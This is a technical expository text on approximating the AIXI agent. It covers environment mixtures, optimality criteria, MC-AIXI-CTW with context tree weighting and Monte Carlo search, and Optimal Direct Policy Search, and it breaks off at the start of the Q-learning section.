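# Approximating AIXI without an explicit environment model

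## AIXI, its environment mixture, and what doing without a model would mean

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts as well as possible in a world it knows nothing about in advance. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised it around 2000 by combining two older theories (Hutter, 2003, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*). Sequential decision theory specifies how an agent should act when it knows the probabilities of what may follow. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, predicts data from an unknown source by giving simpler explanations more weight. AIXI considers every world a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions that do best on the weighted average.

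AIXI therefore depends on a model, which it uses before each action to forecast what it would observe. Model-free agents instead learn how much reward each action tends to bring and favour the actions with the highest estimates. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, point out that practitioners mostly use model-free methods, while theorists had until then proved optimality in general environments only for agents with an explicit model. Whether an agent that learns only about reward could come close to AIXI depends on what counts as a model and what "close" means. Both questions require the definition of AIXI first.

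### Actions, percepts and returns

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, the agent picks an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image or a chess position) and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action after any history. An environment, written ν, gives the probability of each percept after any history and action. Multiplying these probabilities along a history gives the probability that the policy and environment together produce it.

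The definition puts no limit on memory, so the first action may decide the thousandth percept. Most of the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms for that case typically rely on visiting every state many times. In the general setting, the history grows with every step, so an agent is never in exactly the same situation twice, and this causes much of the difficulty for agents without a model.

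The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

$$R_t=(1-\gamma)\,\bigl(r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots\bigr)$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The factor in front of the sum scales it so that returns, like rewards, lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than about 460 steps ahead together have less than one per cent of the total weight. The number of steps after which the remaining weight falls below a chosen tolerance is called the effective horizon.

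The value of a policy after a history h is the return it can expect from there. The Q-value, or action-value, is the expected return from taking a given action a now and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

$$Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)=\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)\,\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(hae)\bigr]$$

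The value of a history is the average of its Q-values over the actions the policy might take. Each Q-value averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the history extended by one step, over the percepts that might follow the action. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the equations for the optimal policy, whose values are written V* and Q*.

An agent that knows its environment could in principle solve these equations, limited only by computing time. An agent that has the Q* values doesn't need to predict percepts, because taking the action with the highest value is optimal. Solving the equations requires the environment's probabilities, but it is only one way to obtain those values.

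### The mixture, the simplicity prior and AIXI

Suppose now that the agent does not know the environment but has a list of candidates, each with a prior probability w(ν). The environment mixture, written ξ, is their weighted average:

$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_t\,\|\,a_1\ldots a_t)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\;\nu(e_1\ldots e_t\,\|\,a_1\ldots a_t)$$

The double bar means "if the agent takes these actions". The mixture is itself an environment that assigns a probability to each possible next percept. As the history grows, Bayes' rule gives more weight in the next forecast to candidates that assigned high probability to the percepts the agent received, and less to the others.

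AIXI's list contains every computable environment, and each environment ν has a prior weight of 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a world with a 30-bit description starts with about a million times the weight of one that needs 50 bits. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis with a software demonstration of such agents, Aslanides (2016) traces the inclusion of every environment to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits, and the weighting to Ockham, who advised preferring the simple ones. One of his mazes shows the difference the prior can make. The reward dispenser was close to the start, at one of the positions that counted as simple. A Bayesian agent with equal weights on all positions overrated the remote corners and went deep into the maze before it had searched properly near the start. An agent that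 tried the simplest hypothesis first searched the near cells in order.

AIXI is the policy that maximises expected return in this mixture. Hutter's main step was to take the Bellman equations and put ξ wherever the true environment's probabilities would stand. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes out the resulting plan for a finite number of steps, here up to step m:

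$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\,\mathbb{E}_{e_t}\,\max_{a_{t+1}}\,\mathbb{E}_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\,\mathbb{E}_{e_m}\bigl[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\cdots+\gamma^{m-t}r_m\bigr]$$

Each 𝔼 averages over the next percept with the mixture's probabilities, given everything before it. The agent evaluates the formula from the inside out. It finds the best last action for every history that could exist just before step m, averages over the percepts that could have led there, finds the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the present. The inner averages use the weights the mixture would have after those imagined percepts, so the plan accounts for what the agent would have learned by then.

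The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions, two percepts and ten steps, there are already more than a million branches. The greater obstacle is that AIXI is uncomputable. Some programs never produce their next output, and no algorithm can determine which ones in every case. A computer can add up the contributions of the programs that have produced their output so far, and this sum approaches the correct value from below, but there is no way to compute how much is still missing. A forecast is a ratio of two such sums, so at any finite time it may be too high or too low. If two actions have exactly the same value, the order of their estimates may also keep changing forever. A contributor to the LessWrong forum thread *new intro textbook on aixi* names both the amount of computation and uncomputability as obstacles.

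Leike showed that AIXI is not even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if the program never indicates that it has settled. Policies whose value in the mixture is within some ε of AIXI's are limit computable, because a small tolerance removes the need to resolve exact ties. Hutter had already constructed a fully computable variant, AIXI*tl*, which outperforms any other agent with computing time t and program length l. Its own computing time is on the order of t · 2^l, which is too long for practical use.

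### Two buttons

Suppose an agent plans in a mixture of two environments, each with two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5 in both. Button B always gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and its prior assigns probability 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to the second.

With one press left, A is better. It pays 0.5 for certain, and B pays 0.4 on average.

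With two presses left and no discounting, pressing A twice yields 1.0. Now consider starting with B. The first press brings 0.4 on average, as before, but it also settles which kind of button B is. With probability 0.4 it pays 1, and the agent presses it again for another 1. With probability 0.6 it pays nothing, and the agent goes back to A for 0.5. The total is

0.4 + (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.1.

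So the agent tries B first, giving up 0.1 on the first press and gaining 0.2 on the second. The gain arises because AIXI's formula takes the maximum over the second action inside the average over the first percept, which lets the agent choose its second press after seeing the result of the first. The calculation includes no bonus for curiosity. An agent that had to fix both presses beforehand could do no better than pressing A twice, for a value of 1.0.

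In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect in AIXI in general. Actions that reduce uncertainty raise expected reward in the long run, so planning favors them without a separate rule for exploration. They add that this applies only to exploration that promises to be useful, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain.

The value of information depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the agent keeps pressing buttons forever, with discount factor γ. Staying with A has value 0.5, while trying B once and keeping whichever button proves better has value 0.4 + 0.3γ. Trying B is therefore worthwhile only if γ is above one third. A more impatient agent presses A forever and never finds out about B, which is optimal under its own prior.

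### Why a mixture learns

It is not obvious that averaging over infinitely many mostly wrong worlds should produce good forecasts. The reason is a simple inequality. Let μ be the true environment and suppose it is somewhere in the list. All terms in the mixture's sum are positive or zero, and one of them is w(μ) times the truth. For any event A, therefore, and any policy π,

$$\xi^{\pi}(A)\;\ge\;w(\mu)\,\mu^{\pi}(A)$$

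where the superscript marks the probabilities that arise when π meets that environment. The mixture gives every event at least the truth's probability times a fixed fraction, the truth's prior share. This property is dominance. In terms of coding it means that the mixture's total surprise at any sequence of percepts, counted in bits, exceeds the true environment's by at most K(μ). A world with a 1,000-bit description can cost the mixture 1,000 bits of extra surprise over the whole of an endless history. Spread over millions of steps, that leaves very little error per step.

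The button example also illustrates this if B's payouts are random. A good B now pays 1 on 80 per cent of presses and a bad B on 20 per cent, with the priors still 0.4 and 0.6. Before B is pressed, the forecast probability of a payout is 0.44. Each payout multiplies the odds that B is good by four, so after three payouts in a row the probability that B is good is about 0.98. The forecast is then 0.79, close to the true probability of 0.8 for a good B.

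A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 turns this into a general statement. It uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q, the largest disagreement between them about any event:

$$D(P,Q)=\sup_{E}\,\bigl|P(E)-Q(E)\bigr|$$

The theorem requires that every event with probability zero under the mixture also has probability zero under the true distribution, and dominance guarantees this. Then, with probability one, the total variation distance between the mixture's forecast and the true forecast, both given the history so far, goes to zero. This distance covers events that depend on the entire infinite future, not just the next percept. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy's values under the two forecasts differ by at most this distance. An agent with a mixture therefore learns the true value of the policy it is following.

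The theorem gives no rate at which this happens, and it has two conditions that matter for everything built on it. The first, which theorists call a grain of truth, is that the true environment must be in the list. This is harder to ensure when the process to be learned depends on the learner. AIXI's list is enormous, but as Genewein and colleagues note, AIXI is itself uncomputable, so the list leaves out any world that contains another AIXI.

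The other condition is that the forecasts merge along the futures that the agent's own policy makes likely. For the impatient agent that presses only A, the mixture correctly forecasts 0.5 at every step. But it still has the 0.4 and 0.6 it started with for B, and further presses of A will not change them.

### With a model and without one

A model-based agent learns and uses a predictor of percepts, while a model-free agent learns values or a policy directly. AIXI, with its environment mixture, is fully model-based. Leike writes that model-based methods tend to learn more from the same data but need more computation, which is why most algorithms in practical use at the time of his thesis were model-free.

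The two-press game shows how the model-free route can work. Suppose the game is repeated many times, and each time button B is drawn afresh, with probability 0.4 of being good. An agent keeps a table of the totals it collects after each opening press, without modelling how the buttons produce rewards. If it handles the second press sensibly, the rounds it opens with B end with a total of 2 in 40 per cent of cases and 0.5 in the rest. Its average for B therefore approaches 1.1, the same value the planner calculated from the mixture.

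If the agent still makes its second press at random, however, the table can mislead it. Rounds that open with A then average 0.95 and rounds that open with B average 0.85, because the agent doesn't use what it has learned, so the table ranks A above B. Both entries are correct Q-values for the policy the agent was following, but not for a good policy. The agent has to improve its second press, keep trying B in the meantime, and gradually give the old totals less weight.

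Reinforcement learning calls this the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. On-policy learning, of which SARSA is the standard example, learns the value of the policy the agent currently follows, usually while slowly improving it. Off-policy learning, of which Q-learning is the standard example, learns the value of one policy, typically the optimal one, while following or watching another. Q-learning would value an opening press of B as if the best second press followed, even if the agent had chosen its second press at random, and so would arrive at 1.1 from the careless agent's experience. Leike notes that off-policy methods make better use of data, since old samples remain valid, but are harder to handle once the agent must approximate its values instead of listing them in a table.

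AIXI's setting never resets. The agent has one unbroken history, so a table of returns for each history would never get a second entry on any line. A model-free agent must therefore estimate the return after a history it has never seen from the returns that followed other histories. This is also a prediction problem, and the tools that let a mixture of environments learn might apply to it too. The agent has much less to predict, only a single number for each action, whereas AIXI predicts everything it will ever observe. But that number depends on the agent's own future behaviour, while a forecast of the percept that follows a given action does not.

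### What it would mean to come close

"Close to AIXI" has several meanings, and an agent can do well by one of them and badly by another.

Bayes-optimality is the property that defines AIXI. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it achieves the highest expected return under a given prior, which is its value in the mixture ξ. The comparison between policies starts at the first step, when the agent knows nothing, and depends entirely on the prior. Kim and Lee also use a weaker version, asymptotic ε-Bayes-optimality, which requires only that the policy's value in the mixture eventually stay within ε of the highest value.

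Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, turns the same idea into a graded scale. An agent's score is the average of its expected rewards across all computable environments, weighted by the simplicity weights. Genewein and colleagues observe that AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. If the two-button world replaced the full list of environments and γ were 0.5, an agent that always pressed A would score 0.5, one that always pressed B would score 0.4, and the Bayes-optimal agent would score 0.55. With discounting, the score depends mostly on an agent's early steps, so an agent that becomes excellent only after a very long period of learning may score poorly.

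The weights can also be criticized because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. Leike showed that an unlucky or malicious choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically, and he concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. This weakens the case for treating closeness to AIXI as good in itself, whichever kind of agent achieves it.

Strong asymptotic ε-optimality leaves the prior out of the comparison. It requires that in every environment ν of the class, with probability one,

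$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\;\bigl[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\bigr]\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

where the history h is the agent's own up to step t. In words, the agent's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible from the history it has reached. "Strong" refers to the demand that this hold at every late step. Weaker versions let the agent fall short now and then, provided the gap vanishes on average over time, or in expectation. The phrase "from the history it has reached" matters as much. If the agent has ruined its prospects early on, the best possible value from there is low too, and the agent passes the test.

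The impatient button-presser shows how much this differs from Bayes-optimality. With γ = 0.2, trying B has a value of 0.46 under the mixture, less than A's 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent always chooses A. If B actually always gives a reward of 1, the agent gets only half the possible return at every step and never comes within ε of the optimum for any ε below 0.5. AIXI is also not strongly asymptotically optimal, for much the same reason.

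The self-optimizing property concerns how well an agent performs when it takes over from another policy, called the historic policy, that has produced the history so far. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments and a historic policy if its value from those histories converges to the best possible value in every environment of the class. This is an off-policy version of asymptotic optimality. Kim and Lee recall that Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is self-optimizing for a given class and historic policy whenever any policy is.

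The button example shows why. If the earlier player tried B even once, the record includes B's reward and the mixture's weights reflect it, so an agent that plans in the mixture plays perfectly as soon as it takes over. If the earlier player only pressed A, no successor can be sure of pressing the right button first in both worlds. No self-optimizing policy exists in that case, so AIXI's lack of the property is not a fault. An agent that keeps only a table of returns cannot use the earlier play in the same way, because those returns depend on what the earlier player did after each press.

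### The open question

Catt listed a model-free variant of AIXI first among the open problems in his thesis. He saw no reason to assume that only agents with a model could solve the general reinforcement learning problem. He wrote that defining such a variant and showing that it performs well would "be of great interest", and he credited the idea to Leike. Kim and Lee list three works between 2018 and 2024 that raised the problem, including Catt's thesis and the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024).

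Catt counted AIXI*tl* as an existing model-free approximation of AIXI, and thought one could argue the same of methods that first compress the history into a small set of states. For Markov decision processes, he named Q-learning and the newer Compress and Control. His phrase "performs well" does not specify a standard of performance. Kim and Lee state the problem more strictly, as proving that a model-free algorithm is optimal in general environments. Their agent AIQI is the first with such a proof, which establishes strong asymptotic ε-optimality.

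## MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation that keeps the environment model

AIXI is uncomputable, and its search through possible futures takes too much computation even for small problems. For an agent with 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, each further step multiplies the number of futures by 64. Planning four steps ahead means searching 64^4 (about 17 million) futures, and planning eight steps ahead means searching about 280 trillion.

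AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable variant, avoids this search by choosing among ready-made programs. It considers every program of at most l bits that runs for at most t steps per cycle, a cycle being one action and the percept that follows. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXI*tl* admits a program only if there is a proof, below a fixed length, that its estimates never exceed its true value in the mixture. In every cycle it runs all admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate, so its computing time is on the order of t · 2^l, and l = 100 already allows about 10^30 programs. Before its first action, AIXI*tl* must also check every possible proof up to the length limit, which typically takes even longer. Hutter also points out a gap in the guarantee, which is that AIXI*tl* rejects programs that act well but have no short proof of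 a high value.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009; journal version 2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first version of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps AIXI's environment model and planning but approximates both to reduce computation. It replaces the mixture over all computable environments with context tree weighting (CTW), a data compression algorithm, and replaces exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search.

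### Context tree weighting

CTW predicts one bit at a time, so the agent first writes its actions, observations and rewards as strings of bits. The simplest way to predict a bit is to count. After a zeros and b ones, the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator puts the probability that the next bit is a one at

$$P(1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

This probability is 1/2 before any data and 3/4 after a single 1. Multiplying the successive forecasts gives the probability of the whole string, which depends only on the numbers of 0s and 1s.

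A single pair of counts can't capture any pattern in the order of the bits, so a context tree keeps separate counts for different sequences of preceding bits. The root counts every bit. Its two children split the bits by the bit that came just before each one, their children split them again by the bit before that, and so on down to a maximum depth D. Each way of pruning this tree is a different model of the data. One model might use only the last bit, while another uses the last three bits, but only if the most recent was a one. A maximum depth of five allows 458,330 models, and each further level roughly squares the number.

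CTW averages over all of them with one rule. Let P_KT(n) be the probability that the estimator at node n gives to the bits counted there. The weighted probability of the node is

$$P_w(n)=\begin{cases}P_{KT}(n) & \text{at depth } D\\[4pt] \tfrac12 P_{KT}(n)+\tfrac12 P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1) & \text{above it}\end{cases}$$

where n0 and n1 are the node's children. The first half covers the models that stop at this node, and the second half covers those that look further back. The children's probabilities multiply because they account for separate sets of bits. Each choice between stopping and splitting halves a model's initial weight, so complicated trees start with less, as complicated worlds do in AIXI. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf. Updating the average over all models therefore takes on the order of D operations.

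A tree of depth one is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the string so far is 010101. The first bit only provides context, leaving the bits 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 to predict.

| Node | Zeros | Ones | KT probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root (all bits) | 2 | 3 | 3/256 |
| Previous bit was 0 | 0 | 3 | 5/16 |
| Previous bit was 1 | 2 | 0 | 3/8 |

The two children together give the string a probability of 5/16 × 3/8 = 15/128, ten times the root's. The weighted probability at the root is

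$$P_w=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{3}{256}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{15}{128}=\tfrac{33}{512}$$

Both models started with a weight of one half, so after five bits the model that uses the previous bit has 10/11 of the total weight. The next bit will follow a 1. The root's estimator gives a zero the probability 5/12, and the estimator for bits after a 1 gives it 5/6. The weighted average is 35/44, or about 0.80, so the mixture favours continuing the alternating pattern.

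### From bits to an environment

An environment model doesn't have to predict the agent's actions, so Veness and colleagues made CTW action-conditional. The bits of each action join the context, but no estimator counts them. They also used a separate tree for each bit of the percept, with the earlier bits of the same percept as part of its context, so that the trees can pick up structure within a single observation. The result is an environment mixture of the same form as ξ:

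$$\xi_{CTW}(e_1\ldots e_t\,\|\,a_1\ldots a_t)=\sum_{T}2^{-\Gamma(T)}\,P_T(e_1\ldots e_t\,\|\,a_1\ldots a_t)$$

Here T runs over the tree models instead of all computable environments, and Γ(T), the number of bits needed to describe the shape of the trees, replaces K(ν). The agent can compute this mixture exactly, which is impossible for ξ. The time per cycle doesn't grow with the length of the history, so the agent can run for millions of cycles.

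Veness and colleagues proved that the forecasts converge if the trees are deep enough and the percepts depend, in an unchanging way, on a limited number of recent actions and percepts. The total expected squared error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of cycles. The grain-of-truth condition fails slightly, because the true environment has fixed probabilities while the estimates in every tree model keep shifting as the counts grow, so none of the models is exactly true. The result still holds because the estimates approach the fixed probabilities fast enough.

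### Planning by sampling

To choose an action, the agent simulates possible futures with this model and averages the rewards it finds there. Monte Carlo tree search directs most of the simulations towards promising actions. It stores a search tree whose nodes are possible continuations of the current history, each with a visit count and an average total reward. At a history h in this tree, the simulation takes the action that maximises

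$$\hat V(h,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(h,a)}}$$

The first term is the average total reward after action a, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. T(h) is the number of visits to h, and T(h,a) is the number of times the search has tried action a there. The second term favours actions with few trials, and the constant C sets its strength. Suppose C is 1 and the search has visited h 100 times. One action has an average of 0.6 from 90 trials, and another has an average of 0.5 from 10. Their scores are about 0.83 and 1.18, so the search tries the second action next.

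After each simulated action, the agent samples a percept from CTW's forecast. When the simulation reaches a history that isn't in the search tree, the search adds it as a new node and continues with random actions up to the planning horizon. The search then uses the total reward to update the averages at every node along the path. After a set number of simulations, the agent chooses the action with the highest average, takes it in the real environment, receives a percept, and starts the next search.

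The simulated percepts also update the counts in the context trees, and the agent reverses these updates after each simulation. Later forecasts in a simulated future therefore reflect what the agent would have learned by then, as they do in AIXI's formula. This is why button B was worth trying in the two-button example. With unlimited simulations, the averages converge to the values of the exact plan. Veness and colleagues also argue, though not with full rigour, that the agent's long-run average reward approaches the optimum in environments of the kind described above where no mistake is permanent.

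Veness and colleagues tested the agent with horizons of 2 to 12 steps, and the search selects an exploratory action only if the benefit arrives within the horizon. The approximation therefore loses part of AIXI's built-in exploration, so they had the agent take random actions while it was learning, with a probability that fell over time.

### The 2011 results

The tests covered eight small problems and a version of Pac-Man. The agent first learned with random exploration. Veness and colleagues then turned the exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table lists the agent's score and the resources it needed for optimal or near-optimal play. The last column gives the score with a simpler planner that used the same model and number of simulations. This planner compared only the possible first actions and chose all later ones at random.

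| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
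| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In most of these problems, the agent can't directly observe something it needs to know. In Tiger, one of two doors has a tiger behind it (−100) and the other has gold (+10). Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the correct door 85 per cent of the time. After listening once, opening the more promising door is worth −6.5 on average. If listening again gives the same answer, the value rises to about +6.7, so a good player has to listen more than once. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door. The simpler planner scored −0.97 there, close to what an agent would get by listening forever.

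In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then play paper. This earns an average of 0.25 per round, which equals the agent's score. To find this strategy, the agent has to learn that losing to rock guarantees a win in the next round if it plays paper.

On most of the problems, though, the simpler planner did about as well as the full search. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest choice of problems, in which an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. The results are therefore stronger evidence for CTW than for the tree search. The agent also matched or beat two earlier algorithms that learn from histories, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem. But it could need a lot of data. It took five million cycles to learn to play Kuhn poker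 well, even though the game uses a deck of only three cards.

Pac-Man was much larger, with about 10^60 underlying states. The agent moved through a 17×17 maze with four ghosts and had no map. Each observation was 16 bits encoding adjacent walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. The agent gained 10 for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. Planning exactly over four steps would involve more than 10^21 branches, while the agent used 500 simulations per action during learning.

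MC-AIXI-CTW's Pac-Man scores rose with both experience and search effort. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight, possibly because its trees used only the last 96 bits of history, which is less than four game cycles at 26 bits each. Researchers later used Pac-Man to compare MC-AIXI-CTW with hQL, a model-free method.

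### Richer models

Veness and colleagues named the restricted model class as a main limitation. The agent does poorly if no tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and they thought it could not handle real images or sound. A model-free agent that uses context trees to predict returns has a similar limitation.

Most later approximations that keep the model have tried to enlarge this class. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) replaces the most recent bits with true-or-false statements about the whole history, so the model can use events from long ago. It keeps the tree search and tests the agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) lets a human operator add new candidate models while the agent runs. Both agents move some way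 towards learning only about reward, since the 2022 agent selects its statements by how well they predict rewards and the 2023 agent weights its models by the same standard. The 2011 agent is still the usual reference for implementations of this kind, and *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) cites it for practical approximations of AIXI.

### The cost of search and the growth of errors

A better model doesn't remove the need to search before every action. In Tiger, the agent spent more than ten seconds per action on an eight-core machine, even after it had learned the game. U-Tree and Active-LZ store estimates of long-term value and pick the action with the highest one, which takes less computation per action. In Aslanides's maze, even an agent that knew the true environment never found the reward dispenser when it ran very few simulations. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable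 Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes expensive tree search as common among model-based algorithms. Kim and Lee reran MC-AIXI-CTW as the baseline for their model-free AIQI-CTW, which chooses actions much faster because it does no tree search.

To make the search more efficient, Veness and colleagues trained a second CTW predictor on the actions the search had chosen, and used its predictions in place of random actions in the simulations. This improved the agent's play in the cheese maze and, in preliminary tests, in other problems.

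Errors in the model can also build up over a long simulation. Each simulated percept becomes part of the context for the next forecast, so one wrong percept can make later ones wrong too. If a model had a 99 per cent chance of getting each percept right, a 10-step simulation would be free of errors about 90 per cent of the time, and a 100-step simulation only about 37 per cent.

Veness and colleagues' upper bound on the squared error of the agent's value estimates grows with the cube of the horizon. Two of the three powers arise only because total reward gets larger over more steps. The third arises because an error in the forecast for one step affects the value estimates made at many earlier steps. Actual errors may grow more slowly than the bound. Tests with horizons of at most 12 steps provide little evidence on whether they do, because the effective horizon for γ = 0.99 is about 460 steps.

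A short horizon limits the build-up of errors but leaves out later rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that agents which plan a fixed number of steps ahead, and rely on a prediction of their own actions after that, do not always converge to optimal long-term planning. An agent that predicts the return directly makes one forecast per action, however long the horizon, and simulates no percepts in which errors could build up.

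## Policy search and Q-learning on summaries of the history

An agent without an environment model has to learn from past returns, but in AIXI's setting no history occurs twice. Two lines of work from around 2010 avoided this by restricting the problem. Optimal Direct Policy Search (ODPS) assumes a task that keeps restarting, so the agent can test each policy many times from the same starting point. Feature reinforcement learning sorts histories into a small set of states, so the agent visits each state many times and can learn values for it.

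### Testing every program

AIXI assumes that some program computes the environment, whereas *Optimal Direct Policy Search* (Glasmachers and Schmidhuber, 2011) assumes that some program computes a good policy. Its method, ODPS, works through a list of all programs that read the history and output a probability for each action. The environment can be any partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with a finite number of hidden states, even if its probabilities aren't computable.

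The algorithm runs in epochs. In epoch n, the agent

1. takes the first N programs on the list,
2. follows each of them for E episodes, with at most C steps of computation per action,
3. picks the program with the highest average success, which usually means total reward, and
4. follows that program for X further episodes.

All four numbers grow without limit from one epoch to the next, so the agent eventually runs every program with as much computing time as it needs. If a program hasn't finished when its time runs out, the agent uses whatever action probabilities the program has written down so far, so it doesn't need to determine which programs would run forever. ODPS evaluates each program by running it and adding up the rewards, whereas AIXI*tl* requires a proof about the program.

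Let ρ(π) be the expected success of policy π in one episode, and let π_n be the policy that the agent picks in epoch n. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber proved that

$$\rho(\pi_n)\;\longrightarrow\;\sup_{\pi}\,\rho(\pi)\quad\text{in probability,}$$

where the supremum covers all programs and all limits on computing time. The average success over all episodes so far, tests included, converges to the same value.

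The proof requires two conditions on the growth rates. First, the number of episodes per program, E, must grow faster than the number of programs, N, so that N/E goes to zero. If σ² bounds the variance of an episode's success, then by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that any of the N averages is off by ε/4 or more is at most 16σ²N/(Eε²), which also goes to zero. When all averages are that accurate, the chosen program is within ε/2 of the best one tested. Second, the N·E test episodes must become a vanishing share of the total, so that losses during testing stop mattering.

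The guarantee also requires the mean and variance of an episode's length to stay below limits that hold for every policy. Otherwise, one candidate that never finished its episode could hold up the search forever. Restarts matter just as much, because they give every program the same starting conditions. In AIXI's single unbroken history, a bad candidate could ruin the prospects of every later candidate. Kim and Lee name the episodic setting as the main difference between ODPS and their agent AIQI, which does not need restarts.

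### The price of testing policies one by one

The convergence theorem gives no rate, but Hoeffding's inequality shows how much testing such a search can take. If the return of each episode lies between 0 and 1, the average over E independent episodes misses the true mean by s or more with probability at most

$$2\,e^{-2Es^{2}}$$

Suppose two policies have expected returns that differ by 0.1. Their averages are in the right order if each is less than 0.05 from its expected return. With s = 0.05 and a total error probability of 5 per cent for the two policies together, the inequality requires about 880 episodes for each policy. Applying it directly to the difference between the averages reduces this to about 300 episodes for each. Either way, a gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many episodes.

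Longer lists of policies require more episodes mainly because each policy needs its own trials, which don't improve the estimate for any other policy. For a million policies, about as many as there are 20-bit programs, the first calculation gives 3,500 episodes each, or 3.5 billion in all. In AIXI's mixture, by contrast, a single percept updates the weights of all environments.

Glasmachers and Schmidhuber tested a reduced version of ODPS on a grid of 48 squares with an exit. The agent saw one bit per square and had two actions, which moved it left or right depending on the row and had the opposite effect 30 per cent of the time. Every step carried a penalty between 0 and 1, so the agent had to leave quickly. The best policy is short, although the environment is complicated. It takes one action if the last three bits contain an odd number of ones, and the other action otherwise.

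The list contained tables that assign an action to each sequence of recent observations, rather than all programs, and it started with the shortest sequences. Epoch n tested the first 10n policies for n log(n+1) episodes each, rounded up. The best policy was number 128, so it was first tested in epoch 13, but the agent didn't identify it reliably until about epoch 20. With natural logarithms, the first 20 epochs contain about 80,000 test episodes. In the early epochs, the policy with the best average had often just been lucky, and it did much worse when the agent used it. There are 256 tables for three binary observations and about 4.3 billion for five, so even slightly longer memories would make this search impractical.

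Glasmachers and Schmidhuber do not present ODPS as a practical algorithm, but they suggest making it more efficient by placing promising programs early in the list or by using a more limited programming language. They also point out that the list includes scaled-down versions of AIXI, since these are programs too. The policy ODPS finds may therefore contain an environment model, even though the search doesn't use one.

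### Q-learning

ODPS uses only the total result of an episode. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, learns from every step. It keeps a table with an estimate q(s,a) for each state s and action a. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

$$q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;q(s,a)+\alpha\,\Bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')-q(s,a)\Bigr]$$

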